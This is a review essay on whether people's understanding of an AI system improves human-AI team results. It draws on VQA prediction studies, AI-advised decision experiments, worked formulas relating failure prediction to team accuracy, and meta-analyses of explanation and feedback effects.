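# Evaluating human-AI teams on shared goals: does understanding a model improve joint performance?

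## What it means to understand an AI teammate

A human-AI team is a person and an AI system whose actions jointly determine a result that both are meant to improve. Examples include a driver with a partly automated car and a video-game player with a computer-controlled partner. Much of the research on these teams assumes that people work better with an AI system when they understand it, meaning that they can tell what it does well, where it goes wrong and what it will do next. This is plausible, but few experiments have tested it.

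In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) studied a visual question answering (VQA) model, which takes an image and a question in ordinary language and returns a short answer. They found that people got better at predicting the model's answers and failures after 50 examples with feedback. They did not test whether better prediction makes human-AI teams more successful at a shared goal. In their last paragraph, they leave that question to future work and suggest cooperative games as a way to answer it. An earlier version of the paper, *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), closes with the same question.

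In the 2017 version, Chandrasekaran and colleagues explained more clearly what kind of understanding they had in mind. Psychologists use "theory of mind" for the capacity to attribute beliefs and intentions to others, and the researchers argued that people also need a "theory of AI's mind", a sense of the system's strengths, weaknesses and quirks. They thought laypeople needed only an intuition for its behaviour, not knowledge of its internal workings.

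### A guessing game

Suppose a person has twenty pictures on a screen and an AI system has access to one of them, the hidden picture. The person does not know which one it is. The person types questions, the AI system answers, and after a few rounds the person picks pictures until the right one turns up. (Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, built a game along these lines.)

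This is a cooperative game, meaning that all players receive the same score, so no player gains from another's loss. The team score measures the result of their joint play. In the guessing game, it is the number of picks, and lower is better. Other games count wins, points or minutes.

The shared score matters for a test of understanding because understanding does not always help when interests conflict. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both end up worse off if both do it. If they play a fixed number of rounds, and each knows when the game ends, knows that the other knows, and so on far enough, they will reason backwards from the last round and betray each other from the first. Players who understand the situation less deeply can go on cooperating.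 In the guessing game, nobody has a reason to betray, so better understanding cannot make the result worse in this way.

Now suppose the person asks how many people are in the hidden picture, and the answer is "2". What the person does with that answer depends on their mental model of the AI system. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a mental model as an internal representation of a system that people build from their prior expectations and their interactions with it, and use to predict its behaviour and decide what to do. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it more narrowly as the person's understanding of the system's strengths, its weaknesses and the boundaries of its errors. Sanchez and colleagues complain that researchers use the term loosely. Researchers also try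 to measure mental models through interviews, drawings and prediction tests, which rest on different assumptions and are hard to compare.

The VQA model in the 2017 and 2018 papers had no explicit way of counting, and it often fell back on "2" when somebody asked "how many". A player who does not know this will keep the pictures with two people and discard the rest. A player who does know it will hardly react. Bayes' rule puts a size on the difference:

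P(picture | answer) ∝ P(answer | picture) × P(picture)

The player's mental model of the system supplies the term P(answer | picture), the probability that the system would give this answer if that picture were the hidden one. In an invented example, five of the twenty pictures show two people, and the system answers "2" for all five but also for 60% of the other fifteen. An answer of "2" then raises the chance that the hidden picture shows two people from 25% to 5 / (5 + 0.6 × 15), or about 36%. A player who trusted the system to count correctly would put that chance at 100%, and after an answer of "2" would rule out the right picture nearly two times out of three.

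Understanding is the accuracy of a person's mental model of the AI, which people show by correctly predicting its behavior or correctly answering questions about it. In the prediction tests, people saw a picture and guessed the model's answer, while in the guessing game they see the answer and have to work back to the picture. Chandrasekaran and colleagues expected people who are good at the first task to be good at the second, but left measuring this for later.

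Researchers try to improve a person's mental model of an AI in two main ways. An explanation shows the person why the AI gave an answer or how it chooses its actions, for example with a heat map of the parts of an image that most affected its answer. Familiarisation teaches the person about the AI before the joint work starts, through documents, feedback or practice. For instance, *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared reading about an AI teammate with training alongside it and with no preparation.

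### Teammates and advisers

In the guessing game, the AI system acts in the task. In many other experiments on "human-AI teams", the AI system makes a suggestion and the person accepts or rejects it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls this AI-advised human decision making. For each case, the AI recommends an action, the person decides, and the reward depends on that decision.

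In a game built to study this understanding, online workers label boxes as defective or not, with help from an assistant named Marvin that is right 80% of the time. Accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents and accepting a wrong one costs 16. The worker can also press a "compute" button, which always finds the right label but earns nothing. Always accepting therefore earns an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per box, the same as never accepting. Marvin's errors follow a pattern (for example, it might fail on every blue square), and a worker who knew the pattern perfectly would accept only the correct recommendations and average 3.2 cents per box. The true labels are random, so workers can't get better at judging boxes and can make money only by learning when to trust Marvin.

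In this setting, the mental model clearly affects the score. Halfway through 150 boxes, Bansal and colleagues replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. When the new version made errors where the old one had been reliable, teams did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because workers had to learn a new pattern of errors.

There are good reasons not to apply this result to teammates. The mental model that a worker needs for Marvin is very simple. Bansal and colleagues write it as a function m: x → {T, F}, which gives, for each input, whether to trust the recommendation. A player in the guessing game needs to understand much more. The player chooses which question to ask, and so partly determines what the AI system does next. Knowing not to trust a doubtful answer is only a start, because the player also wants to know which pictures would have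 produced it. The game also has no compute button. The player cannot see the picture, so they cannot reject the AI's contribution and do the job alone. An explanation could therefore be excellent for accept-or-reject decisions and nearly useless for choosing questions, or the reverse.

Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, make a similar argument from a survey of the field. They sorted 54 experimental studies by how the team members depend on each other, whether their roles are interchangeable, who leads and how they communicate. The largest group, with 18 studies, is the "AI Assistant", where one AI system advises one person who makes the final decision. In only four studies do a person and an AI system play the same role side by side, as when both drive cars in the football video game *Rocket League*. In six more, the partners have different roles and must go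 back and forth, typically because one cannot do every action or lacks information that the other has. The guessing game would fit best in this group. Hughes and Habli conclude that insights from the assistant studies are unlikely to transfer to the side-by-side pairs, since the two groups have almost no team characteristics in common. They base this on how the teams are structured and did not test whether any particular finding transfers. One author coded all the studies.

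Pooled results loosely support the same conclusion. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined experiments from 420 papers in *AutoAnalysis* (2026) and found better joint results where the person and the AI divided the labour, for example by handling different sub-tasks. They describe the analysis as exploratory, and other features of those experiments may be responsible. Their earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), compared each human-AI combination with the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The combination did worse on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (a standardised difference of −0.27). On tasks where people created something, the estimate was positive (0.19) but not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Neither division exactly matches the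 distinction between advisers and teammates (the guessing game itself ends in a choice from a fixed set), but both are reasons not to generalise across all human-AI teams.

### From information to a better score

Anybody who claims that understanding an AI teammate improves results is claiming that four things happen in order:

1. Somebody gives the person information about the AI system.
2. The person's mental model becomes more accurate.
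3. The person acts differently in the task.
4. The team score rises.

Researchers on explainable AI have long assumed something like this. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) explicitly hypothesise that good explanations lead to a good mental model, which leads to appropriate trust and good performance. The later version of their paper, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), keeps the diagram of this hypothesis but concedes that it is deficient as a psychological model. It uses the diagram to show where researchers need to take measurements, which seems the right use for it. Changed behaviour should be a separate item in the list, because a person can learn more about a system without acting differently.

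Any of these links can fail, and the first can fail when people read too much into the information, so that it doesn't improve their mental model. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried their own prediction tasks, they found it easy to "overfit" to the explanations and see patterns that did not exist. For example, a player in the guessing game might see the heat map highlight a dog in three rounds where the system answered correctly, and decide that the system is reliable about dogs.

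The link from mental model to action is less obvious, and there is old evidence that knowing more about a system doesn't always help people work with it. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had people control moderately complex systems simulated on a computer and then answer written questions about them. Verbal instruction improved people's answers but not their control. A player could likewise pass a quiz on the AI system's weaknesses and still ask it to count. Instruction did improve control when people also had to talk aloud as they worked, although talking aloud alone did not.

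Finally, the person may change their behaviour sensibly and still get the same score. For example, a player might learn that the system cannot count and switch to questions about colour. The system answers these correctly, but all twenty pictures show green fields, so the answers rule nothing out. An experimenter who recorded only the number of picks would conclude that the teaching had failed, even though the first two links held and the choice of pictures prevented any improvement.

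### Understanding that people cannot put into words

Berry and Broadbent also found the reverse of their instruction result. Practice made people better at controlling the systems but no better at answering questions about them. This may be because someone who controls a system well keeps it in a few states, and so sees less of what a questionnaire covers.

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe and colleagues count an agent as having understanding if it adequately takes into account the consequences of its actions, the behaviour of others, or the causes of that behaviour, such as beliefs and preferences. The agent's predictions may be implicit. One of their examples is tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It is well adapted to partners who return a favour, whether a game theorist chose it or evolution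 produced it. Another example is a sports team that trains until it coordinates by intuition. At the other end of the spectrum are agents that reason from an explicit model of the other player. They can jump to a way of cooperating that nobody has tried yet, but they risk relying on a wrong model.

On this view, a player who has drifted away from counting questions after thirty games would count as understanding the AI system, even if the player cannot say why. This is a sensible description of good teams, but it creates a problem for an experiment. If playing well is itself the evidence of understanding, no result could count against the claim that understanding improves play. The experiment needs a measure of understanding that does not come from the score.

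One way to measure understanding is to ask people to explain the system, but this is demanding. People may not be able to report everything they understand, as *Measures for explainable AI* notes, and they sometimes overestimate how well they understand complicated systems. Predicting the system's answers is easier, because a player can guess that it will answer "2" without knowing why. But a prediction test may miss a habit that appears only in play, since choosing a good question is different from predicting the answer to someone else's. If a team's score rises while the player's predictions stay poor, the player may have understood something the test did not measure, or may just have had more practice at the game.

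## Why measure team results as well as predictions and trust

Prediction tests and trust ratings are proxy measures when researchers use them in place of the team score. They are quick to collect, but they don't always rise and fall with the score. Most of the evidence for this comes from experiments in which an AI system advises a person. An adviser is a poor model for a partner in a game, but each answer in an advice task is right or wrong, so researchers can work out how much a better prediction helps the team.

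### Predicting an AI and deciding with it

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) argued that their field made two mistakes. The first was testing how well people can predict an AI system's decisions instead of how well they decide with its help. A prediction test makes people study the AI and its explanations, but people making a decision can ignore both, and often will, to avoid the effort of careful thinking. The second was relying on ratings of trust and preference, which are easy to manipulate. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed the bias.

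They then ran one task in two forms. In the prediction form, 183 online workers looked at 24 pictures of plates of food. For each plate, a simulated AI had to decide whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. The workers saw the true fat content and guessed what the AI would decide. The AI was correct on 18 of the 24 plates. For half the session it explained its decisions with four pictures of plates it treated as similar, and for the other half with a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

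In the decision form, 102 workers judged the plates themselves. Eighteen of them had no AI, 19 saw its recommendations alone, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations, again with one kind of explanation in each half. Buçinca and colleagues got these results for the two kinds:

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction task: trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Prediction task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
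| Decision task: trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Decision task: correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

In the prediction task, 62% of people preferred the AI that showed similar plates. In the decision task, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, although they were much worse at overruling it when it was wrong. A designer who relied on the decision-task ratings would have chosen the explanation with which people caught fewer errors.

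The evidence against prediction accuracy is weaker than the evidence against ratings. People predicted equally well with both explanations, and their overall accuracy in the decision task did not differ significantly between the two, so prediction accuracy correctly reflected the overall result. It did not reflect the difference between the explanations when the AI was wrong. The workers were also poor at predicting this AI. They could see the true answer, so guessing that the AI would always be right would have scored 75%, but they scored 64%. Still, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

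They attribute the reversal to effort. The ingredient lists took more thought, and in the decision task people could skip the thinking and follow the recommendation. In a small follow-up consistent with this account, eleven people did the decision task in person while talking through their reasoning. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. Talking aloud may have made them engage with the explanations. It mattered in Berry and Broadbent's experiments too. Asking players to think aloud may make them think more than usual.

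Ratings have also differed from results in live play. People have rated robots higher even though the expert participants worked more slowly. In the card game Hanabi, people have preferred one partner to another that scored no worse.

### An AI about as accurate as the person

Workers got 46% of the plates right without AI, 68% with its recommendations alone, and 74% with recommendations and explanations. The AI's own accuracy was 75%, so even the workers who saw explanations would have done slightly better by always agreeing with it.

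In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found this pattern throughout the earlier studies they reviewed. In one, on spotting deceptive hotel reviews, people alone got 51% right, the AI 87% and the team 75%. When the AI is much better than the person, an explanation can raise the team's accuracy by getting people to agree with the AI more often, whether or not they understand it. Bansal and colleagues therefore asked for complementary performance, a team result better than either the person or the AI achieves alone.

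To give teams room for this, they chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Two tasks were judging whether beer reviews and book reviews were positive or negative. The AI got 84% right on both, while people in pilot tests got 87% on the beer reviews and 85% on the book reviews. The third task was a set of logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), where the AI got 65% and people got 67%. They recruited 1,626 people and had about 100 in each condition after screening. After each item, all participants learned whether they had been right. On the review tasks, they could also earn a bonus, but not by always following the AI.

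Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw explanations, which were highlighted words in the reviews and short written arguments for the LSAT questions. Every kind of team was more accurate than either the AI or people alone. On the beer reviews, for example, teams with confidence scores reached 89%, against 84% for the AI and 82% for people alone. But explanations did not improve significantly on confidence scores in any of the three tasks. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy therefore rose on the questions the AI got right and fell on those it got wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

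The book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, explaining its answer raised accuracy by 5% compared with showing only its confidence. The researchers suggest that most people could spot these mistakes themselves. But elsewhere in the paper they say the AI's errors on the book reviews correlated closely with people's own, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

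Participants liked the explanations more than the results justified. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw explanations chosen by one of the researchers called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence scores.

Bansal and colleagues also tried an explanation that gave reasons for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. As intended, people agreed with the AI less in those cases, but team accuracy did not rise significantly. They point out that this may be because people who disagree with the AI still have to solve the problem correctly themselves.

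### When spotting the AI's errors helps

The same point can be put as a formula. Let a be the probability that the AI is right. When it is right, the person accepts its answer with probability s, and otherwise works out an answer alone, which is correct with probability h. When the AI is wrong, the person rejects its answer with probability f, and then finds the correct one with probability w. If the person accepts a wrong answer, the team is wrong. Adding up the ways to be right gives:

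Team accuracy = a[s + (1 − s)h] + (1 − a)fw

Compare this with failure prediction, a test in which a person says whether the AI will answer a given question correctly. If people accept exactly those answers that they believe to be right, their score on the test is:

Failure prediction = as + (1 − a)f

The person's own ability, h and w, is missing from the second formula. In an invented example, the AI is right 70% of the time (a = 0.7), people accept 80% of its right answers (s = 0.8), and they get 60% of those same questions right on their own (h = 0.6). Some teaching about the AI's weaknesses then raises the share of wrong answers they reject from 50% to 70%. The value of this depends on w:

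| Own accuracy where the AI is wrong (w) | Share of wrong answers they reject (f) | Failure prediction | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 71% | 73.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 77% | 77.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 71% | 67.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 77% | 68.6% |

The teaching works equally well for both groups on the prediction test, but its effect on team accuracy differs. People who can solve most of the questions the AI gets wrong gain 3.6 points and end up well above the AI's own 70%. People who find those questions hard gain 1.2 points and remain below 70%, so they would score higher by accepting all the AI's answers, even though they are now much better at recognizing when it is wrong.

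A team beats its AI only if the person rescues more wrong answers than they spoil right ones:

(1 − a)fw > a(1 − s)(1 − h)

In the example, people change 5.6 right answers to wrong ones in every hundred questions. With w = 0.2 and f = 0.7, they correct only 4.2 wrong answers, and they would have to catch about 93% of the AI's errors to make up the difference.

Failure prediction can even improve while the team gets worse. A point gained in failure prediction by rejecting more wrong answers adds w points to team accuracy, but a point gained by accepting more right answers adds only 1 − h, which is 0.4 here. Suppose that w = 0.6 and that an explanation makes people more trusting, so they accept more right answers (s rises from 0.8 to 0.9) but reject fewer wrong ones (f falls from 0.5 to 0.3). Failure prediction then rises from 71% to 72%, while team accuracy falls from 73.4% to 72.6%. Bansal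 and colleagues' explanations mostly made people accept more answers, whether right or wrong.

The formula treats h and w as fixed, but people probably reject the AI's answer more often on questions they know well. It also assumes the final answer is either the AI's or the person's own, which leaves out any solution they reach by working together.

When a task has only two possible answers, anyone who is sure that one is wrong knows the other is right, so w is effectively 1 and h is 0, and team accuracy equals failure prediction. The plates and the reviews were tasks of this kind, so if people's predictions and decisions didn't match there, it was probably because they did not pay the same attention to the AI in both settings. The LSAT questions had four options, so people could also have been held back by not being able to find the right answer. That would matter a great deal in the guessing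 game, where the player cannot see the picture.

### Answers that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2022) argues that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a path through it. Without an explanation, the person has to trust the answer or solve the maze themselves. If the AI also draws the path, the person can quickly check whether it crosses a wall, and needs to solve the maze only if it does. Highlighting the words in a review that influenced an AI's answer does not let the person check whether the answer is right.

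In the formula, an explanation that people can check raises both s and f. With perfect checking both are 1, and team accuracy becomes a + (1 − a)w, which can't be lower than the AI's own accuracy. Even the weaker group in the example would rise from 68.6% to 76%. Of that 7.4-point gain, 5.6 points come from no longer replacing right answers with wrong ones, and the rest from catching more errors. This is a reason to be wary of teaching people only about an AI's failures, because they may also come to distrust its right answers, and the team can then lose more than it gains.

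Fok and Weld give a more extreme example, in which an AI sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10% of the time. Two people, Avery and Blake, are 80% and 50% accurate on their own, and both can tell perfectly when the AI is right. With its help, Avery reaches 82% and Blake 55%. The example also counts against another popular proxy, appropriate reliance. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines this as following an AI's correct advice after being wrong oneself, or ignoring its incorrect advice after being right. Avery and Blake both make the best possible use of the AI's advice, yet their results are 27 points apart.

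To support their claim, Fok and Weld sorted earlier experiments by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answers. They found only five studies with complementary performance that they could credit to explanations, and the explanations in all five allowed such checks. Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves, after the results were known. One of the five is a study of trivia questions by Feng and Boyd-Graber, which Bansal and colleagues count in their review among the studies without complementary performance. Weld is also an author of that review. The results with the plates fit the claim better than one might expect, because four pictures of supposedly similar food let people see that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries.

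Fok and Weld limit their claim to single decisions. They accept that an accurate account of how an AI works may help a person understand its abilities better over time. They also describe a person who knows that an AI hardly ever gives a false positive, and so accepts its positive answers and scrutinises the negative ones without needing an explanation of the case at hand. Familiarisation would aim to teach this sort of pattern, so their argument does not settle whether familiarisation works.

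### Two readings of the same 74 papers

The 2024 meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. On average, people working with an AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the AI working alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The first figure may be too high, because tests for publication bias suggested that experiments were more likely to be published if the AI had helped. Whether the AI explained its answers did not significantly affect team performance.

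Whether people or the AI did better alone mattered much more. Where people did better, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI did better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate at both tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team 69%. On pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That may be true, but the pattern can be explained without it, because people who are good at a task have a higher h and w. Even with the same s and f, they change fewer right answers to wrong ones and correct more wrong ones.

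Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers and found that participants mostly had no chance to learn. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases without practice. Only 10 of the 74 gave participants outcome feedback, meaning the correct answer as they went along. Without it, people can see what the AI recommends and why, but they never find out when it is wrong, so they have little to build a mental model of the AI from.

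When people got explanations but no feedback, teams did worse on average than their better member alone (−0.31, 95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). When people got both, teams did better on average than that member (0.30), but this estimate comes from only 24 effect sizes and its interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. The difference between the two conditions was 0.60 (0 to 0.94). When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to find out how reliable the AI is.

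None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally. The comparison is therefore between studies with different tasks and participants, and Berger and colleagues call their results correlational. For example, the experiment by Bansal and colleagues is one of the ten with feedback, and Berger and colleagues' supplement lists 36 effect sizes from it, more than from any other. Its teams achieved complementary performance both with and without explanations, and the researchers had deliberately matched the AI's accuracy to people's. In a comparison between studies, some of the benefit of that matching could look like a benefit of feedback. Berger and colleagues ran 12 further models that accounted for other features of the studies, and the effects kept the same direction. That makes their conclusion more credible, but it can't rule out the influence of differences that nobody coded.

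An experiment outside the 74 did assign feedback at random. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021, presented at a conference in 2024), Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples who met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants made each prediction first alone and then with advice from an AI that was about 79% accurate. Some saw which factors influenced the AI's predictions in general, some saw which factors influenced its prediction for that couple, and some saw no explanation. In half of the conditions, participants also learned the outcome after each prediction.

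Feedback made people follow the AI more in both of Ahn and colleagues' experiments, but it significantly reduced their errors in only one. Explanations did not improve accuracy in either experiment, and they worked no better with feedback than without it, contrary to what the reanalysis would suggest. Feedback also made people's use of the advice more erratic. The share of predictions that went further than the AI's own rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from its advice rose from 3% to 7%. Some people went against the AI's advice after following it had led to a bad result.

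This is the better design for the causal question, but it covers one task in which outcomes are hard for anyone to predict, with ten scored cases per person. Bar charts of the factors behind a prediction also give people no way to check it. Feedback could still make explanations useful for tasks where an AI's errors follow a pattern that people can learn.

Trust and accuracy do sometimes rise together. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), people answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a virtual agent and saw the correct answer after each one. Explainability was associated with both higher trust and better performance. But trust ratings cannot replace a measure of performance, because the two can rise together in one experiment and move in opposite directions in another.

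Neither meta-analysis covers teams like the one in the guessing game. Vaccaro and colleagues included only experiments that reported results for the person alone and the AI alone, which excludes tasks that neither can do alone. In more than 95% of the systems they analysed, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision.

### What proxy measures are good for

Prediction tests are still worth running, partly because they cost less than experiments with realistic tasks, which Buçinca and colleagues admit take time and money and could slow the field down. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, want researchers to evaluate human-AI teams much more often, but they would not test every new model with people. They propose benchmarks of the AI alone for basic screening, cheaper substitutes for team tests while a design is changing quickly,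 and real participants for systems close to deployment. One possible substitute is an AI model that imitates a human user, although Kulveit and colleagues expect current models to underrepresent people's fatigue, biases and variety.

Prediction tests can also detect improvements that a team score would miss. In the worked example, the teaching raised failure prediction by 6 points and team accuracy by 3.6 or 1.2 points. If both measures vary about equally from person to person, detecting a gain of 3.6 points takes nearly three times as many participants as detecting a gain of 6, and detecting a gain of 1.2 takes 25 times as many. A small experiment that finds no change in the team score is therefore weak evidence that the teaching was useless.

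Above all, they help show why a team failed. Suppose a team in the worked example scores 67.4%, below the AI's 70%. Its members might notice half of the AI's errors but rarely know the right answer (f = 0.5, w = 0.2). They would get the same score if they knew the right answer 60% of the time but noticed only one error in six. A failure prediction test can distinguish the two cases, because the first team would score 71% and the second 61%. The first team needs help with the task itself, while the second needs to learn when the AI goes wrong.

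## How to measure what people understand about the AI

Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed two prediction tests for Vicki, their visual question answering (VQA) model. In both, a person sees a picture and a question about it. Failure prediction asks the person whether Vicki will answer correctly, while knowledge prediction asks them to pick Vicki's exact answer from the 1,000 it can give. Knowledge prediction is harder, because someone may know that Vicki counts badly without knowing which number it will give. Both tests hide Vicki's answer until the person has made a prediction. Otherwise, people could check the answer against the picture without understanding Vicki.

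### Predicting failures and answers

For the 2018 experiment, the researchers recruited 280 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each worker did one task, with 100 pictures and one of seven questions, such as "Is it raining?", "What room is this?" or "How many people are there?". The first 50 pictures were for training. After each one, some workers learned whether Vicki had been right (in failure prediction) or what it had answered (in knowledge prediction). The other 50 pictures were the test, and nobody got feedback on them.

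| | Failure prediction | Knowledge prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 58.29% (always guess "correct") | 31.43% (always give Vicki's commonest answer to that question) |
| Workers without feedback | 62.66% | 21.27% |
| Workers with feedback | 75.75% | 51.11% |
| Share of the gap between baseline and 100% closed without feedback | 10% | −15% |
| Share of that gap closed with feedback | 42% | 29% |

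Before feedback, workers correctly predicted 21.27% of Vicki's answers, with 1,000 to choose from. That beats the 13.4% they would have scored by always saying "no", Vicki's most common answer overall. But they would have scored 31.43%, without looking at the pictures, by giving Vicki's most common answer to each question, such as "kitchen" when asked about a room or "daytime" when asked the time. About a third of the 30-point gain from feedback only brings workers up to this second baseline. To get the rest, they had to use the pictures, for example by noticing that Vicki bases its counts on the rough layout of a scene.

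Some workers also saw one of three explanations. Bars showed how confident Vicki was in its five most likely answers, without showing the answers. Attention maps highlighted the parts of the picture and the words of the question that Vicki weighted most heavily. Grad-CAM, a technique that traces an answer back through a neural network, highlighted the regions of the picture that contributed most to the answer. None made a significant difference on either test, whether workers saw it throughout, only in training, or only in the test, with no feedback beforehand.

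The confidence bars probably gave workers little useful information. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also trained small neural networks to predict Vicki's failures, using about 81,000 examples. A network that received the top five confidence values got 61.43% right, barely better than always guessing "correct". The Grad-CAM maps were more informative, since a network that received them along with the question reached 73.14%. Workers with 50 examples did not manage to use that information.

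The evidence that explanations don't help is also weaker than you might expect from a study of 280 workers. In the 2017 version, Chandrasekaran and colleagues had two people take each test for each question in each condition, so each average is based on 14 people. Even if all of them were equally good at the task, the difference between two such averages would have a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 points. The study could easily have missed a three-point improvement from an explanation.

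### Allowing for how often the AI is right

A failure prediction score depends partly on the AI's own accuracy. In another experiment in the 2017 version, 88 people with no training predicted Vicki's failures on a wide range of questions. They got 59.88% right, slightly less than the 61.52% they would have got by always predicting success. They predicted success 75.46% of the time. Together, these figures imply that they correctly predicted 79% of Vicki's successes but only 30% of its failures. The average of the two rates is 54.24%, compared with 50% for anyone who always makes the same prediction. So they knew something about when Vicki fails, but the raw score didn't show it because they predicted success too often.

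Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, avoided this problem by fixing the AI's accuracy at 50%. Their 200 participants watched coloured dots for a second, saw which colour the AI judged most numerous and how confident it was, and predicted whether it was right. There were equal numbers of dots in each colour, so only the confidence score could help participants predict. They got feedback on all 50 trials. In the condition where higher confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be right, and the scores were neither too high nor too low, participants' predictions improved from 62% correct in the first ten trials to 86% in the last ten.

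Li and Steyvers also counted hits (the share of the AI's right answers that people predicted would be right) separately from false alarms (the share of its wrong answers that they predicted would be right). In the same group, hits rose from 72% to 90% and false alarms fell from 48% to 18%. A standard way to combine the two is a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who predicts success equally often for right and wrong answers gets a d′ of zero, however optimistic they are. The group averages give a d′ of about 0.6 at the start and 2.2 at the end. For the 88 people who predicted Vicki's failures, it is about 0.3.

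### Ranking what the AI is good at

A player who is deciding what to ask also needs to know which kinds of question the AI handles well. In *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020) asked people to rank how well a VQA model answered questions about actions, objects, attributes such as colour, and counts. Participants ranked the four types after each of 25 blocks, which contained one question of each type. Their score was the correlation between their ranking and the true ranking of the model's performance. Everyone saw the model's five most likely answers with their probabilities, and half saw an attention map first.

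Alipour and colleagues tested two models, with ten people in each group. For the simpler model, the final correlation was 0.757 without maps and 0.805 with them (p = 0.07). For a newer model, whose maps covered whole objects, the correlation was 0.611 without maps and 0.921 with them (highly significant). The p-value for the simpler model is above the usual threshold of 0.05, although the researchers describe the improvement as significant for both models.

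This result and the 2018 finding that attention maps did not help can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Knowing an AI's best and worst topics may not help people predict when it will fail. The newer model was right more than half the time on all four question types, from 60% on counts to 88% on actions. Someone who knew only those four figures would predict success every time and score no better than the baseline. With the simpler model, which got only 46% of counting questions right, knowing the figures would add about 2 points. Such knowledge would have added even less in the 2018 experiment, because each worker saw only one question and had no topics to compare.

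The participants also had different information. Alipour and colleagues showed people each picture together with the model's answers, so people could often tell when the model was wrong, and they ranked a performance they had just watched. The workers in 2018 had to predict an answer they had not seen. The models and maps differed too, and with groups of 10 and 14 people, chance may have affected either result.

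A ranking also leaves out how large the differences are. A person who thinks the newer model is 99% accurate on actions and 96% on counts could still rank the types perfectly. The model's accuracy on actions was less than two percentage points higher than on attributes, a difference nobody could detect from 25 examples of each. Correlations in general can miss a consistent bias. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people read a chatbot's system prompt (the standing instructions that shape its behaviour) and predicted how strongly the chatbot would show certain traits. Their predictions correlated with the measured values for all fifteen traits analysed, but they tended to overestimate desirable traits and underestimate undesirable ones such as sycophancy.

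### Scenario quizzes

In a scenario quiz, the experimenter describes a situation and the person predicts what the AI would do. Some recent studies of language models use such quizzes. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer to it, and an altered version of the question. The volunteers predicted GPT-4's answer to the altered version, first without seeing its explanation of the original answer and then after seeing it.

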